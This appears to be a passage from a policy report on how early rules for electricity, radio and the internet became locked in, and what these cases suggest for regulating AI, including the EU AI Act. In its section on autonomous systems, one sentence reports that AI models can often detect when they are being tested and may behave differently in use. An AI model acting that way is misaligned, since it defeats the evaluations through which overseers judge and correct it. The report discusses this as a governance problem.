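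Existing law mostly let the FTC punish companies for deception, such as breaking their own privacy policies, so a company that promised little had little to fear. Self-regulation also depended on private bodies that certified websites and were paid by the companies they certified. In 2014 the best known of them, TRUSTe, settled FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it claimed to make. Congress still had not passed a general consumer privacy law when California passed its own in 2018, and about twenty states have since followed.

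## Why some early rules could not be changed and others could

The British Parliament rewrote the purchase clause of the Electric Lighting Act after six years. The US Congress has kept the 180-day rule for stored email for forty years, although almost nobody defends it. Parliament made its change in 1888, when hardly anyone had built a business under the purchase clause and so hardly anyone stood to lose. Other early rules became harder to change as owners, officials and equipment came to depend on them, and economists have a theory of how that happens.

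### How each user adds to the cost of switching

Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of past events as well as on present conditions. The usual example is the width of railway track. George Stephenson built early railways with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he had used that gauge on coal tramways near Newcastle. According to Puffert's *Path Dependence*, engineers have mostly preferred a wider gauge, yet more than half of the world's railway routes use Stephenson's.

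The economic historian Paul David named three conditions that can lock in an early choice. The parts of the system must fit each other, as wheels fit rails. Users must gain when others choose the same thing, as railways gain from running trains onto each other's lines. And the investment in equipment or skills must be hard to reverse. Railways rarely replace all their track and trains at once, so they replace each worn-out part with one of the same gauge.

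In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers do not care which side of the road they use. Once one side gets ahead by chance, everyone joins it, even if the other side would be better, and small rewards to individual drivers will not get them to switch.

Puffert reproduces a numerical example of the problem from Arthur's later work. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten people who adopt it. Technology B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten. If a hundred people all chose B, their total payoff would be 1,885, compared with 1,495 if they all chose A. But people choose one at a time, so the first picks A and everyone else follows.

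Suppose a government notices this and pays newcomers to take B until B attracts people without help. If *a* people already use A and *b* use B, that happens when

4 + 0.3*b* = 10 + 0.1*a*

| People already using A | Payment the first B user needs | Newcomers to pay | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 20 | 63 |
| 30 | 9 | 30 | 140 |
| 60 | 12 | 40 | 246 |
| 90 | 15 | 50 | 383 |

Each person who adopts technology A adds 0.1 to the payment the next person would need to choose technology B. After ninety adoptions, that payment is six times what it was at the start. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily move an economy off such a path.

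Two other economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, objected that people seldom pass up so large a gain. Starting B costs 63 and is worth 390, so B's owner could sell it cheaply at first and raise the price later. They argued that an inferior choice lasts only where switching would cost more than it would gain, and that such a choice is not really a mistake. Puffert replies that the disputed cases mostly involved new products whose payoffs nobody could foresee, so a choice could become fixed before anyone knew it was wrong. The objection is also weaker for laws, because nobody owns a better statute, so no seller can pay the people who would lose from it and recover the money later.

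### Plugs, voltages and frequencies

American homes get about 120 volts, close to the 110 that Edison's first power station supplied, while European homes get about 230. Berlin's electricity company doubled its voltage to 220 in 1899. It still had so few customers that it could pay for their new lamps and motors with what it saved on copper. Doing the same in the United States today would mean replacing or adapting equipment in more than a hundred million homes.

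Plugs are a similar case. The International Electrotechnical Commission published a common design for 250-volt systems, hoping that many countries would adopt it (IEC 1986). By 2017 only South Africa had adopted it unchanged, and Brazil was using a modified version. That year an Italian who had moved to Britain asked the EU to impose it everywhere. The REFIT Platform, a panel that advised the European Commission on simplifying EU law, estimated in its *Opinion on the submission by a citizen on Plugs and Sockets* (2017) that the change would take more than 75 years, create 700,000 tons of waste and cost €100 billion, or about €200 for every person in the EU.

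The panel advised against it, mainly because every existing system was already safe. *Safety of world plugs and sockets*, from Estonia's standards body EVS, makes a similar point and attributes the variety to the cost of replacing what people already have. The many plugs are a nuisance to travellers, but they don't count as having aged badly, because they still do what their designers intended. In 2022 the EU imposed a common charging port on phones and other small devices, and the European Commission's *Market developments, market fragmentation and technological progress of wired charging* (2026) reviews how that market has developed. Old ports disappear much sooner than old wall sockets because people replace their phones every few years and their sockets every few decades.

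Japan's east and west still run on different electrical frequencies, so power can pass between them only through converter stations. According to Industrial Info Resources, Tokyo bought a German generator in 1895 that ran at 50 hertz (cycles a second), and Osaka bought an American one the next year that ran at 60. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami shut down power stations in the east, the west could send only limited power. Kyodo News' *Unifying Japan's power frequencies would cost 10 trillion yen* (2012) reported that the government's energy agency nevertheless called unification unrealistic.

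A rule can be hard to change because people would have to replace equipment, or because of how politics works. A common EU plug would require people to replace their sockets, but Congress could delete the 180-day rule without anyone having to replace anything. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, applied economists' theory of increasing returns to politics but argued that politics has features of its own. The Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008) lists four of them: politics depends on many people acting together, it is full of existing institutions, people in authority can use it to gain more power, and its workings are complicated and hard to see. All four make an existing policy easier to keep than to replace.

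### Power stations built on a promise

American states gave each electricity company a protected territory and in return controlled its prices. *History of Utility Regulation and Regulatory Agencies*, from the state regulators' association NARUC, calls this the "regulatory compact". Investors paid for power stations that would take thirty years or more to earn back their cost, and they expected the state commissions to allow them that time.

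In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out that regulators gave utilities an incentive to overbuild by tying their profits to the amount they invested. Congress began to let other producers in with a 1978 law that made it slightly easier for independent power stations to sell to the utilities. A 1992 law removed some of the obstacles to using the utilities' wires. From the mid-1990s some states went further and had their utilities sell their power stations or move them into separate companies. A station built under the old rules might never recover its cost at market prices, so many of these states let the utilities charge customers for the shortfall.

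By 2000 every state had at least held hearings on restructuring its electricity market. Then California's new market failed, with soaring prices and blackouts, and other states delayed or cancelled their plans. Cicala (2014) reported in *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?* that no state had passed a restructuring law since and that more than half had barely changed their systems.

Cicala also measured one of the costs of the old system by comparing coal-fired stations that utilities had sold off with similar stations nearby that were still under cost-of-service regulation. The stations sold off paid 12 per cent less for coal, saving about $1 billion a year. Gas-fired stations paid the same as before. The price of gas is public, so a commission could check what a utility paid for it, but coal companies sell under confidential contracts. The regulated coal stations were also more likely to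 install scrubbers, very expensive equipment that removes sulphur from smoke, while others switched to low-sulphur coal. A scrubber adds to the rate base, on which the utility earns its return.

Cheaper coal for power stations does not necessarily mean cheaper electricity for customers, and Cicala notes that the public associates the reform with California and with little benefit to consumers. Under competition, a company with enough power stations could also hold some back and drive up the price, because electricity was very hard to store. The commissions had avoided this danger, so the states that kept the old system may have had better reasons than the influence of their utilities.

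### Radio licences and the people who held them

Radio stations had much less money tied up in equipment than electricity companies did. Their valuable asset was the licence, which they got for free. Each taxpayer lost a little, and most didn't know it, while each station owner had a great deal to protect.

Economists had made the case for selling licences by the end of the 1950s, and Hazlett lists the attempts to charge for them. A bill for annual fees passed the House in 1932 but not the Senate. Representative Henry Reuss proposed auctions for television licences in 1958. The FCC began charging fees on its own authority in the 1970s, but the courts made it refund the money because Congress had not given it that power, which Congress then refused to grant. President Jimmy Carter called for auctions in 1979, and from 1981 the FCC and the White House budget office asked for them almost every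 year.

In 1993, more than forty years after the first published proposal for an auction, Congress agreed to auction radio licenses, but only to newcomers. It exempted broadcasters, license renewals and even some applicants who were still waiting for a lottery.

### A reading of the law by one court

Judges normally follow earlier decisions, which lets people predict what the law will require. *The Path Dependence of the Law* points out that precedent also limits how far judges can adjust to new conditions and gives them less reason to look for such conditions. Hathaway's *Path Dependence in the Law* describes three kinds of path dependence, one of which comes from the order in which decisions are made.

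The order in which cases reached the courts may have affected how judges read Section 230. Less than two years after the law passed, the judges in Kenneth Zeran's case against AOL decided that it protects even companies that know about a defamatory post. AOL had at least removed the posts he complained about, so the judges did not have to excuse a company that had done nothing. By the time Justice Thomas questioned the ruling in 2020, judges had been following it for more than twenty years, and companies had designed their complaint systems around it.

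Bell argues in *Path Dependence and Legal Development* that a rule becomes harder to change as more of the law relies on it. Zeran has become harder to change in this way because courts have applied its reasoning to claims about negligence, harassment and dangerous products as well as defamation. The Supreme Court could still overrule it, and Congress could amend the law, as it did for sex trafficking in 2018.

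Courts can also change a rule that legislators have left alone, as the Sixth Circuit did for old email in Steven Warshak's case. It could act because the Constitution overrides a statute, but judges cannot change a law merely because it is old.

### Town boundaries and the British national grid

The 1888 Act gave electricity companies a longer term but left each town in charge of its own supply. This made sense at first because direct current rarely reached more than a mile and a half from the power station. Bloomfield's *British Electricity History* shows how the arrangement lasted after alternating current and larger generators had made it cheaper to supply a whole region.

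Between 1900 and 1904 Parliament passed twenty Acts setting up regional power companies, but it accepted a clause, named after the Leeds industrialist and MP Sir James Kitson, that let every existing supplier stay out. In West Yorkshire, 15 councils and one company already ran separate systems, some on direct current and the rest on several different frequencies. A regional company opened a large, efficient power station there in December 1904. By the end of 1908, 22 per cent of its capital spending had gone on getting its Act through Parliament and setting up the company, and 33 per cent on the power station.

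In 1912 all 16 older systems still generated their own electricity. None of the towns in the area that started later built a power station, and several bought their electricity wholesale from the regional company. Most of these later towns were small and so had more to gain from buying, but the contrast still suggests that the older systems kept their stations largely because they already had them.

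In 1918 a government committee proposed district boards that could buy power stations even if the owners refused to sell. The House of Lords removed that power from the bill in 1919, according to van der Werf's draft study, *Repeated Regulatory Failures, Electric Utilities in the UK, 1882-1934* (2003). Councils owned about 70 per cent of the suppliers in the study's data and had no shareholders who could profit from a merger. In the United States, electricity companies had asked the states to take control away from the cities, but few British suppliers had a reason to ask for anything similar.

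The Electricity (Supply) Act of 1926 worked by leaving power stations with their owners. A new public body, the Central Electricity Board, built the national grid, bought electricity from the most efficient stations and sold it wholesale to local suppliers. The Science Museum Group's *Central Electricity Board 1926* notes that the existing owners kept their stations. The grid served most of Britain by 1934.

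The grid needed a single frequency, but in 1925–26 Britain's power stations used 14, from 25 to 100 hertz. Changing them was estimated to cost £19 million, or £16.3 million net (Hansard, 1932). The net figure was almost as much as the contracts to build the grid, which had reached £18.2 million by January 1931 (Hansard, 1931). The Board paid suppliers for converting, but the minister had refused to let them claim for losses and damage because he expected "an enormous number of very large claims" (Hansard, 1926). When an MP complained that consumers were paying, Herbert Morrison, the transport minister, replied that the whole industry shared the cost. The MP answered that the industry would pass it on to consumers (Hansard, 1929).

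Britain made the change while it was still fairly cheap. The average person used about 76 kilowatt-hours a year in 1920 and almost ten times as much by 1947. *Principles for the formulation of policy for the Electricity System*, by the Scottish engineering institution IESIS, credits the grid with cutting spare generating plant from 80 to about 15 per cent by 1938 and says that generation costs fell by 24 per cent. Better power stations would probably have brought some of that fall in costs anyway. Coleman (2019), in *Security of Supply*, argues that the government cared more about keeping the power on in peace and war than about efficiency, which would help explain why it finally overcame resistance to the change.

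The 1926 Act did not address the number of local suppliers, since each kept its own customers. Britain had 666 of them in 1931 and still had about 560 when the government nationalised the industry in 1948. Parliament repealed what remained of the 1882 Act in 1989.

### Numbers written into a statute

A definition in a statute stays the same until the legislature amends it, even if the technology changes. The 1912 radio law and the 1986 email law both fixed technical limits in statute. Congress replaced the radio law four years after an appeals court ruled that the Secretary of Commerce could not refuse a licence, and by then anyone with a receiver could hear the interference. The effect of the email law is harder to notice, because an email loses protection once it is more than 180 days old and its owner may never know.

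The Warshak ruling protected most users in practice, which removed much of the pressure on Congress to change the law. Only a small group benefited from the old rule, the civil agencies that wanted to keep reading older email without a warrant, but they were able to stall a bill in the Senate.

If Congress had protected all email that its owner had not abandoned, judges could have considered how cheap storage had become when deciding what counted as abandoned. But that standard would have been harder for the police and email companies to apply than a fixed number of days.

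### Eight early rules compared

| Early choice | Fault recognised | Repaired | Aged badly? | Locked in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British purchase clause, 1882 | 1882 by opponents, widely by 1886 | 1888 | Yes | No |
| US radio law, 1912 | 1923, when a court ruled against the Secretary | 1927 | Yes | No |
| Free radio licences chosen by officials, 1927 | 1951–59 | 1993–94, except for broadcasting | Yes | Yes |
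| Local control of British electricity, 1882 | About 1900 | 1926 in part, 1948 in full | Yes | Yes |
| US electricity monopolies, from 1907 | 1962 | 1978 and 1992 in part, then in under half the states | Partly | Partly |
| 180-day email rule, 1986 | By 2010 | By a court in 2010, never by Congress | Yes | Mostly no |
| Section 230, 1996, as read in Zeran | Disputed | Narrow exception in 2018 | Partly | Partly |
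| US electrical code, 1897 | Continually | In successive editions | No | No |

Judging which rules were locked in is partly guesswork. The case for lock-in is strongest for local control in Britain, because the Act itself created the suppliers that later blocked reform. It is weakest for the email rule, which has survived mainly because of disagreement in Congress. Congress has been able to amend Section 230 but cannot agree on what is wrong with it, and many of the services that would resist a change grew under its protection.

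The two rules that Congress and Parliament fixed fastest had failed completely. The purchase clause had kept companies away, and the 1912 law had left the airwaves in chaos, so even established broadcasters wanted a new one. A rule that attracts investment gains defenders, whether or not it is a good rule. But these eight cases were chosen because they are well known, so they cannot prove a general pattern, and each outcome usually had several causes.

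### Revision, delegation and fixed terms

Private committees can revise the electrical code every three years without a vote in any legislature. Owners of existing buildings put up little resistance, because a new edition mostly applies to new work. The committees have been able to address electric shock, which the 1897 code largely neglected. From the 1970s, new editions required devices that cut off the power within a fraction of a second when current leaks, perhaps through a person's body. The requirement first covered places such as outdoor sockets and bathrooms, and later kitchens.

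A power to change a rule has no effect if nobody has a reason to use it. Each British electricity supplier's permission originally set its maximum price, and Acts of 1899 and 1909 created a way to change these limits. Van der Werf found very little sign that anyone used it to bring prices down. In 1919 the most common limit was still eight pence a unit, while the typical supplier was earning less than one penny a unit. Only two of the 296 suppliers with figures earned more than eight pence on average.

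If a law delegates decisions to an agency, the rules can change without a new statute. The 1927 radio law let the commission reassign frequencies, which Hoover could not do under the 1912 law. But an agency can reverse its rules too often, as the FCC did over broadband, and since 2024 it can no longer count on judges to accept its reading of an unclear law.

A fixed-term permit gives the authority a regular chance to change its conditions. Under the ninety-day radio licences of December 1926, stations had to give up their claims to a wavelength before courts could build a body of property rights, so the commission was able to rearrange the whole band in 1928. Later commissions renewed almost every licence, and owners bought and sold stations expecting renewal, so short terms no longer gave regulators much chance to change the conditions.

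### The radio commission's temporary year

The Radio Act of 1927 contained something close to a sunset clause, an end date that lawmakers can choose to extend. The Senate wanted an independent commission to issue licences, and the House preferred to leave most of the work to the Secretary of Commerce. They agreed that the commission would handle licensing for one year. After that the Secretary would take over, and the commission would mainly hear appeals and settle disputes.

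When the commission's one-year licensing power ran out in March 1928, it had only begun to sort out the stations, and Congress extended the power by another year. Southern and western members thought the north-east had too many channels, so they used the extension to require the commission to divide channels equally among the five regions. In March 1929 Congress extended the power again, until the end of the year, and in December it removed the time limit. The commission kept its licensing power until the FCC replaced it in 1934.

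The deadline therefore gave some members a way to demand a change, but Congress never carried out the handover it had planned. Letting the power pass to the Secretary would have disrupted a reallocation already under way, whereas extending the existing arrangement needed only a short bill.

Similarly, in November 1974, after bombs in Birmingham killed 21 people, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism Act in about two days, with emergency powers that would lapse after six months unless Parliament renewed them. It kept renewing or re-enacting them until 2000, when it replaced them with a permanent law.

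American states have tried sunset clauses on a larger scale. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, which set dates for closing state agencies unless the legislature voted to keep them, and about three dozen states had followed by the early 1980s. Richard Kearney's *Sunset: A Survey and Analysis of the State Experience* (1990) found that about a dozen states had already repealed or suspended their laws. The reviews took up a lot of legislators' time, and the agencies they closed were mostly minor. Texas has had more success, closing or merging dozens of agencies. Its permanent commission has its own staff and studies each agency before the deadline, so legislators have evidence when they vote.

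The USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law that Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, shows how much new evidence matters. Sixteen of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent and set new expiry dates for the other two. The National Security Agency used one of those two to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, a programme that most members of Congress knew little about until Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed it in 2013. When the provision next came up for renewal, in June 2015, Congress let it lapse for a day and then ended the bulk collection.

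An expiry date can also burden the wrong people. Since 1998 American copyright law has banned breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions that last three years. One exemption let people unlock their phones to use them on another network, and in 2012 the Librarian declined to renew it for newly bought phones. More than 114,000 people signed a petition against the decision, and Congress restored the exemption in 2014.

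## How far AI resembles electricity, radio and the internet

People who write about AI policy often draw on earlier technologies, but they give conflicting advice. Most of that advice rests on claims about what lawmakers once did, which can be checked against the early rules for electricity, radio and the internet.

### Did earlier technologies do without laws of their own?

In *AI governance* (2023), the telecoms consultant Brian Williamson argues that there was never a law of steam, electricity or connected computing. He writes that nobody had to assess an application before releasing it, and that governments made new rules only where problems arose, as they did for rail safety. He recommends the same approach for AI.

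Much of this is wrong. Parliament passed a law on electricity supply in 1882, weeks before Edison's first New York power station opened, and Congress required radio licences eight years before regular broadcasting began. Private bodies also ran checks before release. In 1897 anyone who wanted American insurers to accept a new insulating material had to send it for testing before selling it.

Williamson's claim that rules followed problems is better supported, since insurers wrote their wiring rules after a series of fires. The Act of 1882 also applied only to firms that sold electricity to the public, so a factory owner could install a dynamo without needing permission. The Act is the main exception to his history, but it supports his advice because it was one of the clearest failures among the early rules. The 1912 radio law does not support his advice, because it failed by giving officials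 too little power to refuse a licence.

In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Williamson adds that a rule should apply equally to people and machines. If AI makes mass surveillance cheap, he writes, the answer may be a surveillance law. Britain's "red flag" law, which required someone to walk ahead of steam vehicles on the road, shows what can happen when a rule singles out a new technology. Carriages had existing rights to use the road, according to AEI, so regulators imposed on the new vehicles the speed limits they would have liked to impose on horses. Parliament repealed the law in 1896, long after steam vehicles had reached the roads. Vermont passed a similar law in 1894 and repealed it two years later.

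*Law Proofing the Future* finds that new technologies, from the printing press to lifts to chatbots, repeatedly prompt wonder, then fear, then legislation. It concludes that the general law of injury, contract and fraud rarely needs supplementing. General law settled some internet disputes, such as LinkedIn's claim against hiQ. But it also produced the Stratton Oakmont ruling, which penalised Prodigy for moderating its message boards and which Congress later overrode.

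### Regulating effects

In *History's message about regulating AI*, a Brookings essay from about 2019, Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC when it reclassified broadband in 2015, compares regulating AI itself to regulating the wind. He writes that governments regulated the effects of using railway tracks and switches, such as fares and worker safety, rather than the tracks and switches themselves.

Early electrical safety rules targeted hardware because the danger lay there. The 1897 code banned staples on indoor wires, since a damaged wire could start a fire in a church as easily as in a mill. Wheeler's advice fits better where a definition has to keep working as people's habits change, as the FCC's long dispute over how to classify broadband showed.

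Some of AI's risks depend on how it is used, and others come with the model itself. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that one model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code, each with its own risks. A rule for the whole model can refer only to what these uses share, which is mostly technical features such as the model's size. This is a good argument for regulating uses, but it is weaker for dangers that exist whatever the model's owner intends, such as the ability to help anyone with a copy carry out attacks.

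Wheeler's case for setting aside broad fears of AI also depends on the premise that thinking machines were not "on the horizon". He wrote that research on human-like AI was not advancing as fast as people feared, but AI has since advanced much faster than he expected.

### Accidents and opportunists

Clarke and Cooke (2022), in *The 'Old AI'*, looked at early electricity rules for lessons about AI. They spent about two weeks on it, neither is a historian, and Clarke thought the essay more likely than not to contain an important error. They mainly infer that accidents create opportunities for reform, and that people with something to sell will use those opportunities too.

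The New York wire deaths of 1889 fit this. Clarke and Cooke suggest that the deaths created the policy of burying the wires, but they hastened one that already existed. The sinking of the *Titanic* had a similar effect on ship radio, which Congress had already made compulsory on large passenger steamers. In both cases officials tightened or enforced a rule they already had. That supports Clarke and Cooke's advice to prepare for an AI accident, since there may be little time to design a good rule afterwards.

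They cite Edison as an opportunist because he used the deaths to argue for banning his rivals' alternating current. They add that neither type of current is inherently more dangerous, although research on electric shock supports Edison's claim that alternating current is more dangerous. His proposed ban served his company and rested partly on sound evidence, and lawmakers should expect the same mixture from AI companies.

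Accidents also don't always lead to reform. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that was supposed to count the computers on the internet. It copied itself uncontrollably and, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. Researchers had warned for years about weak security. Morris became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the weaknesses remained, and they became much harder to fix once businesses and the public were using the network.

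### Nuclear weapons, encryption and genetic engineering

Vermeer's (2024) RAND study, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compares AI with a different set of four technologies, chosen mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy their rules. Vermeer rates those four on several features but does not rate AI, so the last column here is this report's interpretation of his discussion.

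| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious safety or security risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Military as well as civilian uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hard for newcomers to compete | Yes | Less so over time | No | No | Yes, for leading models |
| Physical things to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Chips, but not finished models |

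Encryption is the most worrying comparison for anyone hoping to stop people copying AI models. For about two decades the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Determined users got hold of it anyway, and there is some evidence that American software firms lost sales abroad. To comply with the rules, some technical standards allowed weak "export-grade" encryption, and researchers were still finding security holes linked to it in 2023.

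Vermeer concludes that no precedent fits perfectly and that the best one depends on how AI develops. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor, he thinks nuclear controls are a useful guide. If the risks are minimal, governments could leave most governance to private bodies, as they did with the internet. If AI is dangerous but cheap, he would look to genetic engineering, where researchers agreed on norms with the help of trusted scientific institutions. AI may fit more than one of these descriptions at once, because even a model that is expensive to train is cheap to copy.

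### Harm that insurers can see

Whole technologies are hard to compare, so it is more useful to ask what each legal instrument needed to work. The wiring code needed harm that someone could see, trace to a cause and pay for, and insurers could do all three with electrical fires.

AI meets these conditions unevenly. The California Report, drawing on an international panel of experts, found clear evidence in 2025 of harm from scams, fake intimate images, biased decisions and breaches of privacy. The evidence on AI-assisted biological attacks, large job losses and loss of human control was growing but incomplete.

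Who pays for harm caused by AI is also unsettled. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* notes that American law has never clearly established when a software maker is liable for physical harm. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel, not the company. Insurers learn nothing about a type of harm if they receive no claims for it, as happened with asbestos.

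Companies may also keep failures to themselves. Many firms joined a US government scheme for sharing information about cyber threats, but few shared anything useful. Sharing works better in aviation, according to CSIS, because companies report incidents to Mitre, a non-profit research organisation, which circulates the reports anonymously.

Testing AI is harder than testing wire, even with good reports. Rubber-covered wire had a single purpose, and any laboratory could soak it in water and measure the result. Wang and colleagues explain that a test of a single-purpose AI system likewise has a clear target, a limited range of inputs and reproducible results. A general-purpose model has no set task to test, and its benchmark score may be a poor guide to how it performs in a particular job.

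### Scarcity and monopoly

Governments licensed radio stations to stop them from interfering with one another, a problem chatbots do not have. Chatbots compete for chips and electricity, but buyers can bid for those, and a shortage raises the price instead of ruining the supply for everyone.

Electricity may still become a source of conflict. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites a projection that AI will use 326 terawatt-hours a year in the United States by 2028. That is about 8 per cent of what the country generated in 2023, and would cost about $23 billion at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The paper argues that AI companies buy power at regulated prices that do not cover its full social cost, then sell their own product at market prices. If so, the remedy is to change how electricity is priced, and the problem is not a reason for radio-style licences for AI.

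Clarke and Cooke suggest that electricity meters are a precedent for monitoring the computing power that AI uses. But suppliers installed meters mainly to bill customers, and a meter reading does not show what a customer used the electricity for or whether that use was legal.

An exclusive franchise made sense for electricity because laying a second set of cables in the same street often wasted money. AI is partly similar, since training a leading model is expensive and serving one more customer is cheap. But an AI company does not need a local network, and its customers can usually switch to another model by changing their software. Williamson also points to the many open models that anyone can download. Wheeler feared that a few companies would control AI by controlling data. That could happen, but competition law would be a more natural remedy than an exclusive franchise.

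### Speed

In his essay, Wheeler makes the best case against simply repeating the past. He writes that the spindle took almost 120 years to spread beyond Europe, which gave societies time to adjust. Esposito and Zhang (2026) write in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* that computing took decades of investment and reorganisation to change how people worked.

In their economic model, a sudden jump in AI's efficiency immediately reduces paid working hours by 4.6 per cent. If the same gain spreads over seven years, hours fall by only about 0.25 per cent, because firms have time to expand and new products appear. They consider gradual spread closer to what has happened so far. These figures come from a simulation and cover only employment, but they show how much damage can depend on pace alone.

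AI is developing quickly, but evidence of its effects is slow to appear. American job records up to early 2026 show no difference between industries that language models could affect heavily and the rest. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that their model predicts this result, but that it would also appear if language models had no effect. Lawmakers who wait for clear figures may therefore wait for years, while language models change several times. None of the three older instruments is well suited to this, though a code that private committees can revise comes closest.

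### Borders

Electricity franchises and wiring codes apply to things that are fixed in place. Radio waves cross borders, so the United States had to leave six broadcasting channels to Canada, but transmitters are easy to find. Internet firms can move, and some sex-advertising sites went abroad after the authorities closed Backpage.

AI is partly fixed and partly mobile. Data centres are large buildings that need a great deal of power, and a government can inspect those on its territory. A finished model is a file that people can send abroad as easily as they once sent encryption software, so any rule that relies on keeping a published model inside a country will probably fail. Governments still have some control over companies that want to sell to their citizens, wherever the model was made.

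### Systems that act on their own

All three instruments rest on the assumption that a person or firm does what the law regulates. Electricians install the wire, broadcasters choose the programme, and users write the post. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that this is no longer true of some AI systems, which screen job applicants, make financial trades and steer what people read with little human involvement. The printing press, electricity and the internet increased the power of people who already had it, but they think advanced AI exercises power itself. They propose treating it as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and companies.

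They say that this does not make AI a person. It is less clear what the label adds, because injured people will still need a human being or a company to sue. The Morris case is a useful precedent because the court held a program's author responsible for something he had not intended it to do.

The California Report notes that AI models can often detect when they are being tested, so a good result may not predict how they behave in use. The people who drafted the early codes did not have to plan for this, because neither electrical wire nor the Morris worm could behave differently during an inspection.

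### The size of the worst case

Fire insurance works because most fires happen separately, so premiums from many buildings can cover the few that burn. It would not work if one fault could burn them all on the same day. Early electrical accidents killed one or a few people at a time, and radio interference at sea threatened single ships.

The potential worst case for AI is much larger than for the earlier technologies, although people disagree about how likely it is. Vermeer wrote in 2024 that scenarios of AI catastrophe were less detailed than those for nuclear war, but the evidence has since grown. The California Report says that by mid-2025 one OpenAI model was outperforming 94 per cent of expert virologists, and that Anthropic had added safeguards to a model because it could not rule out that the model might help people make weapons.

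The size of the possible harm affects how long it makes sense to wait before regulating. A rule that costs $1 billion and removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is worth its cost if the disaster would cost more than $1 trillion. Early lighting companies could not have caused damage near that scale. This calculation is uncertain because nobody can measure the probability of an event that has never happened. Still, Williamson's advice to legislate after problems appear depends on societies being able to repair the damage, which may not be possible with the worst AI risks.

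The law professor Matthew Tokson argues against taking comfort from past technologies. The record is also less comforting than it looks, because leaded petrol and asbestos did great harm for decades before governments acted. People's adaptation to electric light is poor evidence about systems that can act by themselves.

### What a few old cases can prove

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that comparisons can be useful even when the technologies differ, because working out why an old policy would fail for AI is also instructive. But she relays a basic objection, that no one can observe what would have happened if governments had chosen differently.

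With few cases, it is easy to mistake coincidence for cause. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which assesses six AI governance arrangements, says that six cases can suggest patterns but cannot support statistical conclusions. The eight early rules for electricity, radio and the internet also borrowed from each other, so they count as fewer than eight independent cases. The British purchase clause came from a law on tramways, and the test for an American radio licence echoed Wisconsin's electricity law.

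Almost all of the historical cases are British or American. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) acknowledges a similar bias towards Europe and North America in its historical cases, and notes that China's approach to AI standards might offer different lessons. Countries where the state built the electricity network from the start, or never allowed private broadcasting, might also show different effects of early regulation on investment.

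Hindsight distorts the selection of examples as well. Historians write about the purchase clause because it failed, and few people write about a rule that caused no trouble. Politics also influenced which rules existed. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* observes that governments adopted the nuclear controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

Rules that prevented harm are the hardest to find in the historical record. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating microbes that could cause cancer. Vermeer reports that laboratories everywhere observed the pause, and participants at a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety conditions for resuming the experiments. No epidemic followed, but the record would look the same whether the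 precautions prevented one or the experiments were never that dangerous.

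## AI rules based on use and on computing power

Some current AI rules apply to systems based on their use, such as sorting job applications. Others apply to models based on their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU's AI Act has both kinds of rule, while California's and New York's laws on the most advanced models rely on training compute.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

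The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which it defines through two annexes. Annex III lists uses, and the National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Annex I lists EU safety laws for products such as medical devices and lifts. AI in one of these products is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment.

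Whether a system falls under Annex III depends mainly on its "intended purpose". The amended text, reprinted by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Software sold for ranking CVs is therefore high-risk, but a general chatbot isn't, even though a recruiter can paste CVs into it. If the recruiter's firm makes the chatbot its regular screening tool, the firm becomes the provider under the Act and takes on the provider's duties. This makes the firm close to the harm responsible, though it may know very little about how the model works.

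Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep records, and make sure people can oversee and override the system. Their systems must also achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act doesn't set that level for a CV-ranking program, whereas the electrical code of 1897 listed the current each wire could carry. The EU left that kind of detail to technical standards.

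### Late standards and a later law

The European Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. The standards cover areas such as risk management, datasets, cybersecurity and transparency, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, and the national standards bodies vote on the final drafts. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then checks each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider following the standard meets the matching legal requirement. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't must show its compliance another way.

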